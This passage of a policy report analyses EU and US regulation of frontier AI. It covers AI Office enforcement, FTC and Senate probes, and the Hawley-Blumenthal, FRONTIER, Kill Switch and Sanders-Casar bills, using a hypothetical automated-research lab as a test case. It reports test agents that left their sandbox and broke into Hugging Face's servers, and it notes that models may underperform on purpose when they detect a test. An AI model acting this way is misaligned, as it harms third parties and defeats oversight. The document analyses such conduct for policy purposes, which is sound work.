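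The Office's safety team has 38 people. If 5 to 15 companies have to follow the safety rules, that is between two and eight people per company, and they have to cover biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control as well as cyberattacks. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the Office, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Even if all of them went to the safety team, it would have 76 people, fewer than the 100 the Code's drafters asked for before the Omnibus gave the Office more work. In May 2026, five members of the European Parliament from several parties complained that the Office's resources did not match its tasks.

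To fill part of the gap, the Office has chosen a consortium of two consulting firms, Capgemini and Wavestone, and France's national testing laboratory, LNE. ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* reports that Capgemini will model new cyber risks, develop evaluation tools and carry out technical assessments when the Office asks. To find out whether the Lyon company's agent could take over a hospital network, the Office could have the consortium build the practice network and run the tests.

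ITPro also suggests that the programme could lead to compulsory audits before companies release highly capable models. The Act has no such requirement, and a contract for testing services cannot create one. The consortium can, however, make it realistic for the Office to use Article 92, because a right of access to models is of little use without enough people to test them.

Consultants could have conflicts of interest, because Capgemini and Wavestone also advise companies that use AI and may one day assess a model whose developer is a business partner. One organisation quoted by ITPro wants the methods to be rigorous, transparent and resistant to capture by the industry. The AI Office seems aware of the issue, since the European Commission has announced a report on a workshop about the qualifications and independence of external evaluators. The workshop was about evaluators that companies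 hire, but the same standards would make sense for those who work for the Office.

### Whether the powers are enough

Many people who want stricter enforcement think the law already gives the Commission most of what it needs. Before August, researchers and civil society groups urged it in a letter to use its powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably shape enforcement for years. She wanted the AI Office to concentrate its few staff on the most capable models and not wait for a major incident before acting.

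This argument is partly about politics. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under another digital law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with serious consequences. A fine against OpenAI or Anthropic could provoke the same reaction, and officials know this when they decide whether to send a letter or start an evaluation next. Uuk reports that in November, three organisations and several researchers and members of Parliament asked EU leaders to back the full range of measures, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

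Their letter also contains part of the opposing argument. They want the EU to be able to check what providers declare about themselves, including how much computation a model used and how it performed in tests, because the most demanding duties depend on those declarations. The Office needs more than political courage to check them.

Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's leading members on AI, complained to The Next Web that Europe had learned of the Hugging Face attack from "a corporate blog". Uuk told the same outlet that companies should prevent harm, not just correct it afterwards. Their complaints show the limits of the Commission's powers. A request for information asks about an incident that has already happened. A recall withdraws a product from customers, so it would not have stopped agents running on a model that had no customers. The second set of questions came 74 days after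 the first letters.

The Commission has one power that could work earlier, which is to evaluate a model for systemic risk without waiting for an incident or a breach. It could use that power to test how well a model's safeguards hold. If evaluators had found in June that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to leave its sandbox, OpenAI would have had a strong reason to secure its other tests. This would work only if the Office had started early and had enough people to do the testing. The dispute over the Act's exclusion for testing would also hinder evaluations of unreleased models.

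Recall is the Commission's least credible threat. The American export letter in June cut off all users of Anthropic's models, including ordinary ones. A European recall would also cut off hospitals and software firms in the EU, so a company has reason to doubt that the Commission would order one. Fines and binding commitments are more credible. Supporters of early enforcement are therefore right that the Commission can do much more with its existing powers. But their critics are right about unreleased models, where tougher enforcement can't replace a clear duty and regular checks before a test begins.

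### American investigations

American authorities have started inquiries under older laws. Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (September 2026) that an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, had confirmed an industry-wide investigation. According to Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (September 2026), the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, so the attack was not the original reason for it.

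The FTC can compel companies to produce documents and answer questions under oath. The law it enforces forbids unfair and deceptive business practices, has no compute threshold, and applies whether or not the model involved is on sale. If a developer tells customers that its test agents cannot reach the internet, although one of its teams has watched them do so, that could be deception even if the agents run on a model that nobody outside the company will ever use. In Europe, lawyers would first have to argue about whether the AI Act applied to the model.

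The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first breach of its general ban on deception. It usually obtains an order or settlement, and can seek penalties if the company later violates its terms. The agency also has no equivalent of Article 92, which gives European officials an express right to test a model.

Virkkunen said in Lisbon that several American states are investigating too. California's attorney general can use SB 53, and other states can use their consumer protection laws, which apply regardless of how much computation a company used. A state acting alone cannot take a model off the market in the rest of the country, but developers would find it awkward to defend different accounts of the same incident before several attorneys general and the AI Office.

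Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI's part in the breach, as Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (September 2026). Congressional committees can demand documents and question executives in public hearings, but they can't fine a developer or order it to repair a sandbox. The AI Office, by contrast, has to protect the confidential information it receives, so Europeans may never read most of the answers to the letters of August and November.

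## Autumn 2026: superintelligence enters legislation

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic noted that it had used its own models to produce the ratings behind these figures. OpenAI claimed in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

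An independent test produced less favorable results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

Lawmakers worry mostly about where the trend leads. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems design more capable AI systems, which design the next ones. If an agency needs a year to write a rule, the models it had in mind could be several generations old by then.

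### How the subject reached Congress

On 3 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders' office, cites the Hugging Face attack and the AI companies' own promises. Meta had said it would "stop development" of models it could not make safe, and OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar promises. The announcement claims that none of them had taken meaningful steps to keep these promises. That was a little unfair to OpenAI, which had paused some training for two weeks in August, but in February Anthropic had indeed dropped its general pledge to pause, as Semafor reported at the time.

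Nine days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He called for external evaluators inside the laboratories, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed and promised to match that commitment, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down. On 16 September European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen also called for pacing frontier models, according to Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026).

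Several of these leaders had long said they would slow down if others did. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, published by Sen. Bernie Sanders' office in March, quotes Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis saying this. This is a good reason to legislate, because a company that fears its competitors can more easily accept a rule that binds them all than stop alone, but it is a weaker reason for a national law, because both men also made their support depend on what other countries do.

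The November midterms then gave Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, as Lau and colleagues report. In an exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote. The question combined AI with data centers, and voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centers, so many may have been thinking about electricity bills.

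The new majority cannot pass laws on its own. It is four votes short of the 60 normally needed to end debate in the Senate and well short of the two-thirds in each chamber needed to override a veto by President Trump, who opposes anything that might slow the AI industry.

### A laboratory that keeps its model to itself

None of the laws in force in the EU or the American states mentions AGI or superintelligence. They rely on substitutes for these terms, and automated research is a hard case for all of those substitutes.

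Suppose a company in Oakland trains a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and never lets outsiders use it. The company earns $8 billion a year from an older chatbot. Its staff use 10,000 copies of the new model to plan experiments, run them and write the code for a successor. After a year, the model has never disobeyed anyone, but the staff are approving results they can no longer check.

The first model is well above California's compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP, so the law applies from the start of training. Its successor may not be covered. If the copies discover training methods that need only a ninth of the computation, an equally capable model takes about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP and is no longer a frontier model in California. California also counts only the computation that trains or modifies a model, which excludes the research that led to the discovery. With 400 billion parameters and 100 tokens per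 second for each copy, a year of this research uses about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

The EU's test of high-impact capabilities is better suited to efficient successors, because a cheaper model that matched the most advanced ones would still qualify. But the company has duties only if it places the model on the EU market. The Commission could argue that the research is essential to the chatbot, which Europeans use, though this stretches the idea of internal use as much as it did for OpenAI's tests. If the company later sells the successor in Europe, Article 55 will apply to it, but only after the research is finished.

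Rules on loss of control mostly address models that resist human control. The Oakland model follows instructions, and the staff can still stop the work but no longer understand it. The EU Code of Practice deals with this risk better because it lists automated AI research as a separate source of risk, but it applies only to models within the Act's scope.

Internal use is the closest fit, since California would receive the company's risk summaries, but only if its revenue exceeded $500 million. If the laboratory were funded by investors and sold nothing, it would not have to send a summary. A company that plans to build superintelligence before selling anything would therefore have the lightest duties.

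### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill defines superintelligence

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the first of the four main federal bills on 29 September 2025, the day California enacted SB 53. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) defines artificial superintelligence by three characteristics, all of which an AI must have or be easy to modify to have:

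- it can work autonomously and effectively for long stretches, in open-ended environments and toward broad goals;
- it can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks;
- it could potentially modify or enhance its own functions in ways that might plausibly circumvent human control.

The bill's "superintelligence" therefore includes what most researchers would call AGI. The third characteristic is even looser, because the words "potentially" and "plausibly" let it cover a model that has never tried to change itself.

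This vagueness matters little because the definition triggers no duty. A company is covered if it trains a system with more than 10^26 operations, starting when it takes steps to begin the training run. It must then take part in a testing program at the Department of Energy and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights. It may not release the system outside its own custody unless it meets these requirements. The fine is at least $1 million a day, and the text sets no upper limit.

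The department would use the definition to guide its studies. It would assess whether controlled systems could reach superintelligence and propose ways to prevent or manage this, including nationalization. Within 360 days it would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The Oakland laboratory would probably have to take part, because the duty does not depend on release. The bill covers only systems "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", and the laboratory could object that it uses its model only in-house. But American courts interpret commerce broadly, and the model improves products the company sells across the country. The bill has no revenue test, so it would also cover a laboratory without products.

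If the department found from the tests that the model was close to superintelligence, it could recommend containment measures but could not order the company to stop using the model internally. The ban on deployment would have no effect, because the company never intended to deploy the model.

The bill's definition of a loss-of-control scenario would also need to be narrowed before anyone attached a duty to it. It covers any case in which a system behaves contrary to its instructions, so a chatbot that answers in French when asked for English would count.

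Trackers differ on how far the bill has progressed. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* shows only its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced, while The Lobby News' *S. 2938 · 119th Congress · Senate* lists hearings in the Homeland Security Committee. Neither chamber has passed it.

### The FRONTIER Act reaches internal use

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the most detailed of the federal bills, on 23 July 2026. The bill doesn't mention superintelligence. It adopts much of California's law, including the 10^26 threshold, the published safety framework and the definition of catastrophic risk, and adds powers that no American state has.

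The federal bill changes California's wording in two ways that matter for cyber risk. First, it counts help with a "cyber weapon" alongside help with chemical or nuclear weapons, provided the help is not publicly available. A ransomware gang that directs a model at every step probably falls outside California's definition, but this change could bring it within the federal one if the damage were large enough. Second, the bill makes any loss of control of a frontier model a reportable incident, even if no one is killed or injured. The developer would have 72 hours to report it and would have to state whether it involved internal use. Under that wording, OpenAI would almost certainly have had to report the Hugging Face attack, including the part played by its unreleased model.

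Duties grow with a company's size, measured over the previous three years. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must publish a framework, hire an auditor every year and send the Commerce Department a summary of internal-use risks, normally every three months. A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion, must also hire an independent verification organization licensed by the department.

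The verification organization would judge whether the company's precautions are adequate, which the auditors in Illinois do not have to do. To pass, a model's anticipated benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. If the Oakland laboratory put the chance of a $1 trillion disaster at 1 percent, an expected loss of $10 billion, and expected its research to produce $50 billion in benefits, it would pass. A company that believes it is about to cure cancer could justify a great deal of risk this way, and the people who bear the risk may not be the ones who benefit. Much would depend on how skeptically the verifier treated the company's forecasts.

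The bill's strongest power would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines that phrase as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material danger. Read literally, this requires the danger to exist now but allows the disaster to be years away. A court might find this reading too broad and require urgency.

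An order against the Oakland laboratory on 1 March would take effect at once. The company could ask for a hearing until 11 March and would get a decision within 30 days of asking. The first order would lapse by 15 April, so the Secretary would have to issue a final order before then. The final order would last 90 days and could be renewed on a new finding. Defying an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

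An order would also cover later models trained in substantial part on the suspended model's output or weights. This would prevent a company from copying the suspended model into a new one, but automated research creates a gap. If the suspended model had already designed a successor, and the company trained that successor on other data, the order would not apply unless the Secretary added the new model by name.

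The emergency power applies to every frontier developer, including one with no revenue. The framework, audits and quarterly summaries apply only to "large" developers, which must have earned more than $50 million. The Secretary could therefore shut down research at a laboratory that sold nothing, but would have few regular reports that might reveal the research.

The bill would also limit the government by making emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Developers have an obvious reason to want this rule after the export letter that shut off two of Anthropic's models in June. The protection would be incomplete, because officials could still restrict a model on other grounds, such as espionage.

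### What the FRONTIER Act would do to state laws

In exchange for the federal powers, the bill as introduced forbids states to adopt or enforce laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. This preemption has no end date, whereas the draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

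The word "new" could mean only obligations that states create after the federal law passes, which would spare SB 53. But the ban on enforcing such laws suggests a broader meaning, and Trahan's office described the June draft as "federalizing" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. The federal law would probably override those laws' requirements for frameworks, audits and incident reports. California's whistleblower protections fall outside the three listed subjects and would probably survive, as would consumer protection law and rules to protect children.

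Supporters want clear, uniform standards instead of a "fifty-state patchwork", as Representative Scott Peters put it in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Roll Call that the June draft would turn the present floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. So far, state laws vary less than Peters implies, because the three states have largely copied one another. But the federal bill is stricter about internal use than any of their laws, so a state that kept its own law instead of the federal one would not obviously be safer.

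Trahan now seems to agree with much of Carson's objection. Her planned rewrite would preempt only weaker state laws, but there is only an outline of 19 November and no bill text yet, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lau and colleagues add that the rewrite would require disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, and that Obernolte has not accepted the changes. The original bill is still with two House committees, as LegiScan's *US HB9925* shows.

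### The AI Kill Switch Act may miss the breach behind it

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, also introduced a bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), has a drafting stamp of 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion and a week before OpenAI knew it was responsible. Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) nevertheless presents the bill as a response to the attack.

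The bill would require companies to keep the ability to stop a system, cut off particular users or shut the system down completely. It would cover systems developed with more than $100 million of computing at American cloud prices. At $3 an hour for an H100 chip running at half its peak speed, $100 million buys about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is between the EU's threshold and California's. That figure would rise as chips got cheaper.

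A company would have 15 days to report a covered incident to the Department of Homeland Security. The department could then order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime. Penalties would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for breaking the emergency rules.

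Covered incidents include resisting a shutdown, hiding actions from a monitor, and pursuing a goal that neither the developer nor the operator intended. Unintended conduct also counts if it kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage, a tenth of the figure in the state laws. The Hugging Face attack would fit the unintended-goal category, except that an incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test.

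The second obstacle is that the bill covers only companies that make the technology available to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. OpenAI had not released the model behind most of the attack. Broadband Breakfast raises both problems and asks whether the bill would apply to an incident like this one.

Both points can be answered. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and agents that have broken into another company's servers have left that environment. GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, was already on sale. Once OpenAI qualified as a covered company because of that model, its duties arguably extended to every sufficiently expensive system it runs, because the shutdown duty refers to "a covered technology of such covered entity".

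The testing exclusion is the harder problem. The bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so a company could say that the test continued for as long as the agents were trying to solve it. The bill requires the department to update the definitions of covered companies and technologies every year, and the department could use this power to include unreleased models. But only Congress could change the definition of an incident. One more clause would be enough to fix this, if it counted any incident that affects a computer outside the test, whatever the agents were doing when the incident began.

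Even then, a kill switch helps only if somebody knows it is needed. OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any time during the attack, but it had not yet linked them to the attack. The bill would do little in the Oakland laboratory's case, because the laboratory's research model is neither on sale nor misbehaving.

In August, Lieu argued that Congress should act this year because advanced models were already hacking other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). He has some political momentum, since House Democrats elected him to their fourth-highest post on 18 November. He wants a vote before the current Congress ends, but the bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee in late November.

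### The Sanders-Casar bill would ban development

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538) is the only one of the four bills that would outlaw superintelligence itself. According to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, the bill would ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. It would also halt development of "advanced AI" until a new cabinet-level agency had written rules and begun reviewing models.

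The summary gives two alternative definitions. The first covers systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. A very good AI office assistant might meet it. The second covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by undermining the American government, and hardly anything else in law resembles it.

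A "broad range" is also a lower threshold than Hawley and Blumenthal's "most domains". Models already on sale write software, translate, summarize case law and solve university mathematics problems at least as well as many professionals, so a prosecutor could argue that the ban covers them. In their press release, the sponsors refer instead to systems that "surpass human intelligence", a considerably higher bar.

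Crowell & Moring describe further criteria in the bill, including the ability to speed up AI research, enter secured systems without authorization, and keep running when someone tries to shut it down. If any one of these were enough, Claude Mythos would qualify because of its hacking ability. If a system had to meet all of them, a company could avoid the ban by making sure its model could always be shut down.

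The difference matters because a person could face up to 20 years in prison, and a company the "corporate death penalty", which normally means forced dissolution. The new agency would monitor models throughout their lifecycle and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence.

The Oakland laboratory could not avoid this bill by keeping its model in-house, because the ban covers development. Even if the model fell short of superintelligence, the temporary pause would probably stop work on its successor. No other federal bill addresses automated research as directly, but two Democrats have plans that would do so. Crowell & Moring report that Representative Ro Khanna wants to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until safeguards exist, and that Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed wants to ban recursive self-improvement itself.

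When Sanders announced the bill, Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that its likely level of support was unclear. The bill has sponsors in both chambers but has not come to a vote. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), published on 4 December, reported no consensus on which ideas could make it into a final law or whether that law should override state rules. Any bill not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

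| | Hawley-Blumenthal (S. 2938) | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Sanders-Casar (S. 5493, H.R. 10538) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training above 10^26 operations, or taking steps to start it | Training above 10^26 operations; heavier duties depend on revenue and spending | Over $100 million of computing, access for others, and $500 million in yearly revenue from the technology | Superintelligence; for the pause, "advanced AI" |
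| Main duty | Take part in federal testing | Publish a framework, hire auditors, report incidents and internal-use risks | Keep the ability to shut systems down; report incidents | Do not develop or deploy superintelligence |
| Government power | Demand code, data and weights | Suspend development, deployment or internal use | Order a shutdown or a lesser step after an incident | Review models, and supervise the destruction of superintelligence |
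| Penalty | At least $1 million a day | Up to $1 million a day for most violations; $10 million a day and prison for defying an emergency order | Up to $2 million a day; $20 million under the emergency rules | Dissolution of the company; up to 20 years in prison |
| Does it cover the Oakland model? | Probably, but only for testing | Yes | Doubtful | Yes, if the model meets a definition or the pause applies |

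### Promises, dialogues and proposed international bodies

The Trump administration prefers voluntary commitments. In September's White House Accord on Super Intelligence, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia promised internal controls and outside audits. Trump called the accord "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported that month, but no court can enforce it.

The accord has one advantage over most statutes, since nothing prevents an auditor from examining models the company has not released. But the Oakland laboratory would decide whether its auditor saw its research model. AP quotes Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, who warns that oversight is getting harder as models become more powerful, because it is harder for people to understand why the models act as they do. An auditor who depends on the company's goodwill is badly placed to deal with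 this problem.

The European Commission has announced no separate law on superintelligence and maintains that the AI Act already covers such models throughout their lifecycle. That is largely true of models sold in Europe, since the Act's systemic-risk class has no upper limit. But von der Leyen's call for pacing goes beyond what the Act can do. Article 93 lets the Commission act against one provider's model but not slow down an industry, and it may never apply to the Oakland model. She also promised closer cooperation on safety with Canada, the United Kingdom and other like-minded countries, which could help regulators share evidence but creates no new powers.

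The United States and China agreed in late September to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold regular talks. The American side calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026), while the Chinese statement refers to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The channel could be useful if AI agents from a Chinese laboratory broke into an American hospital's computers and officials needed to find out quickly whether anyone had ordered the attack. The agreement does not commit either country to limit what its laboratories build.

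The Sanders-Casar bill would make it American policy to seek agreements that prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world, backed by export controls. OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023 that superintelligence might eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Inspectors could monitor large data centers in a similar way, because these need enormous numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity. They would have more trouble monitoring training methods, which are what the Oakland laboratory's research produces. A method that cuts the necessary computation to a ninth can be stored on a memory stick, and a country that had it could train the same model in a much smaller data center.

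### Whether the law should define superintelligence

A ban on superintelligence has to define what it forbids. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others have called for a ban on developing it until there is "broad scientific consensus" on safety and strong public support, in a statement quoted by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026). The computer scientist Stuart Russell told AP that building superintelligence would be comparable to Russian roulette. If these researchers are right, a law that waits for a measurable incident may come too late, because people might be unable to correct the first serious failure.

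Lawmakers who list dangerous capabilities also have to anticipate them. They could prohibit models that hack, copy themselves or help with weapons, and still face a system that did none of these things but was better than people at planning, persuading and earning money. A general definition would cover that system without listing every way it could cause harm.

It is difficult to determine when a system becomes superintelligent. Suppose a regulator lists 100 kinds of intellectual work, and a model matches the average worker in 83 of them and the best specialists in 41. It is superintelligent under "most domains" if the comparison is with average workers, but not if it is with specialists. None of the definitions in the bills specifies which comparison to use. A company also cannot know whether a model will qualify before training it, although the Sanders-Casar ban would apply from the start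 of development. American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids, and judges would look closely at one with a 20-year sentence.

Specific capabilities are easier to test. An evaluator can test whether a model takes over a practice network, keeps running after a shutdown command or copies its own weights. A company can know in advance what it must not build, and a court can check the result. But these tests quickly become outdated, as the British cyber ranges did, and a model that detects a test may deliberately underperform.

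A vague definition is acceptable if it only determines what officials must study, as in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, but not if people can be imprisoned under it. Binding duties are better based on capabilities, provided that these include automated research and that the duties begin while a model is still inside the laboratory. Trahan's plan for disclosure and audits comes closest to this. Khanna's prohibition would need to specify how much human involvement is enough. Anthropic's Claude led about a quarter of the company's research in August, under supervision, and reasonable people could disagree about whether that already counts as AI building AI.

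Someone other than the developer would also have to measure how much research is automated. The best-known figure comes from a company that rated its own work with its own models. A law could require every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, to let outside evaluators estimate how much of its research runs without human direction and check whether its staff can still explain the results. In the Oakland laboratory, such an evaluator might have noticed the problem months before anything went wrong.
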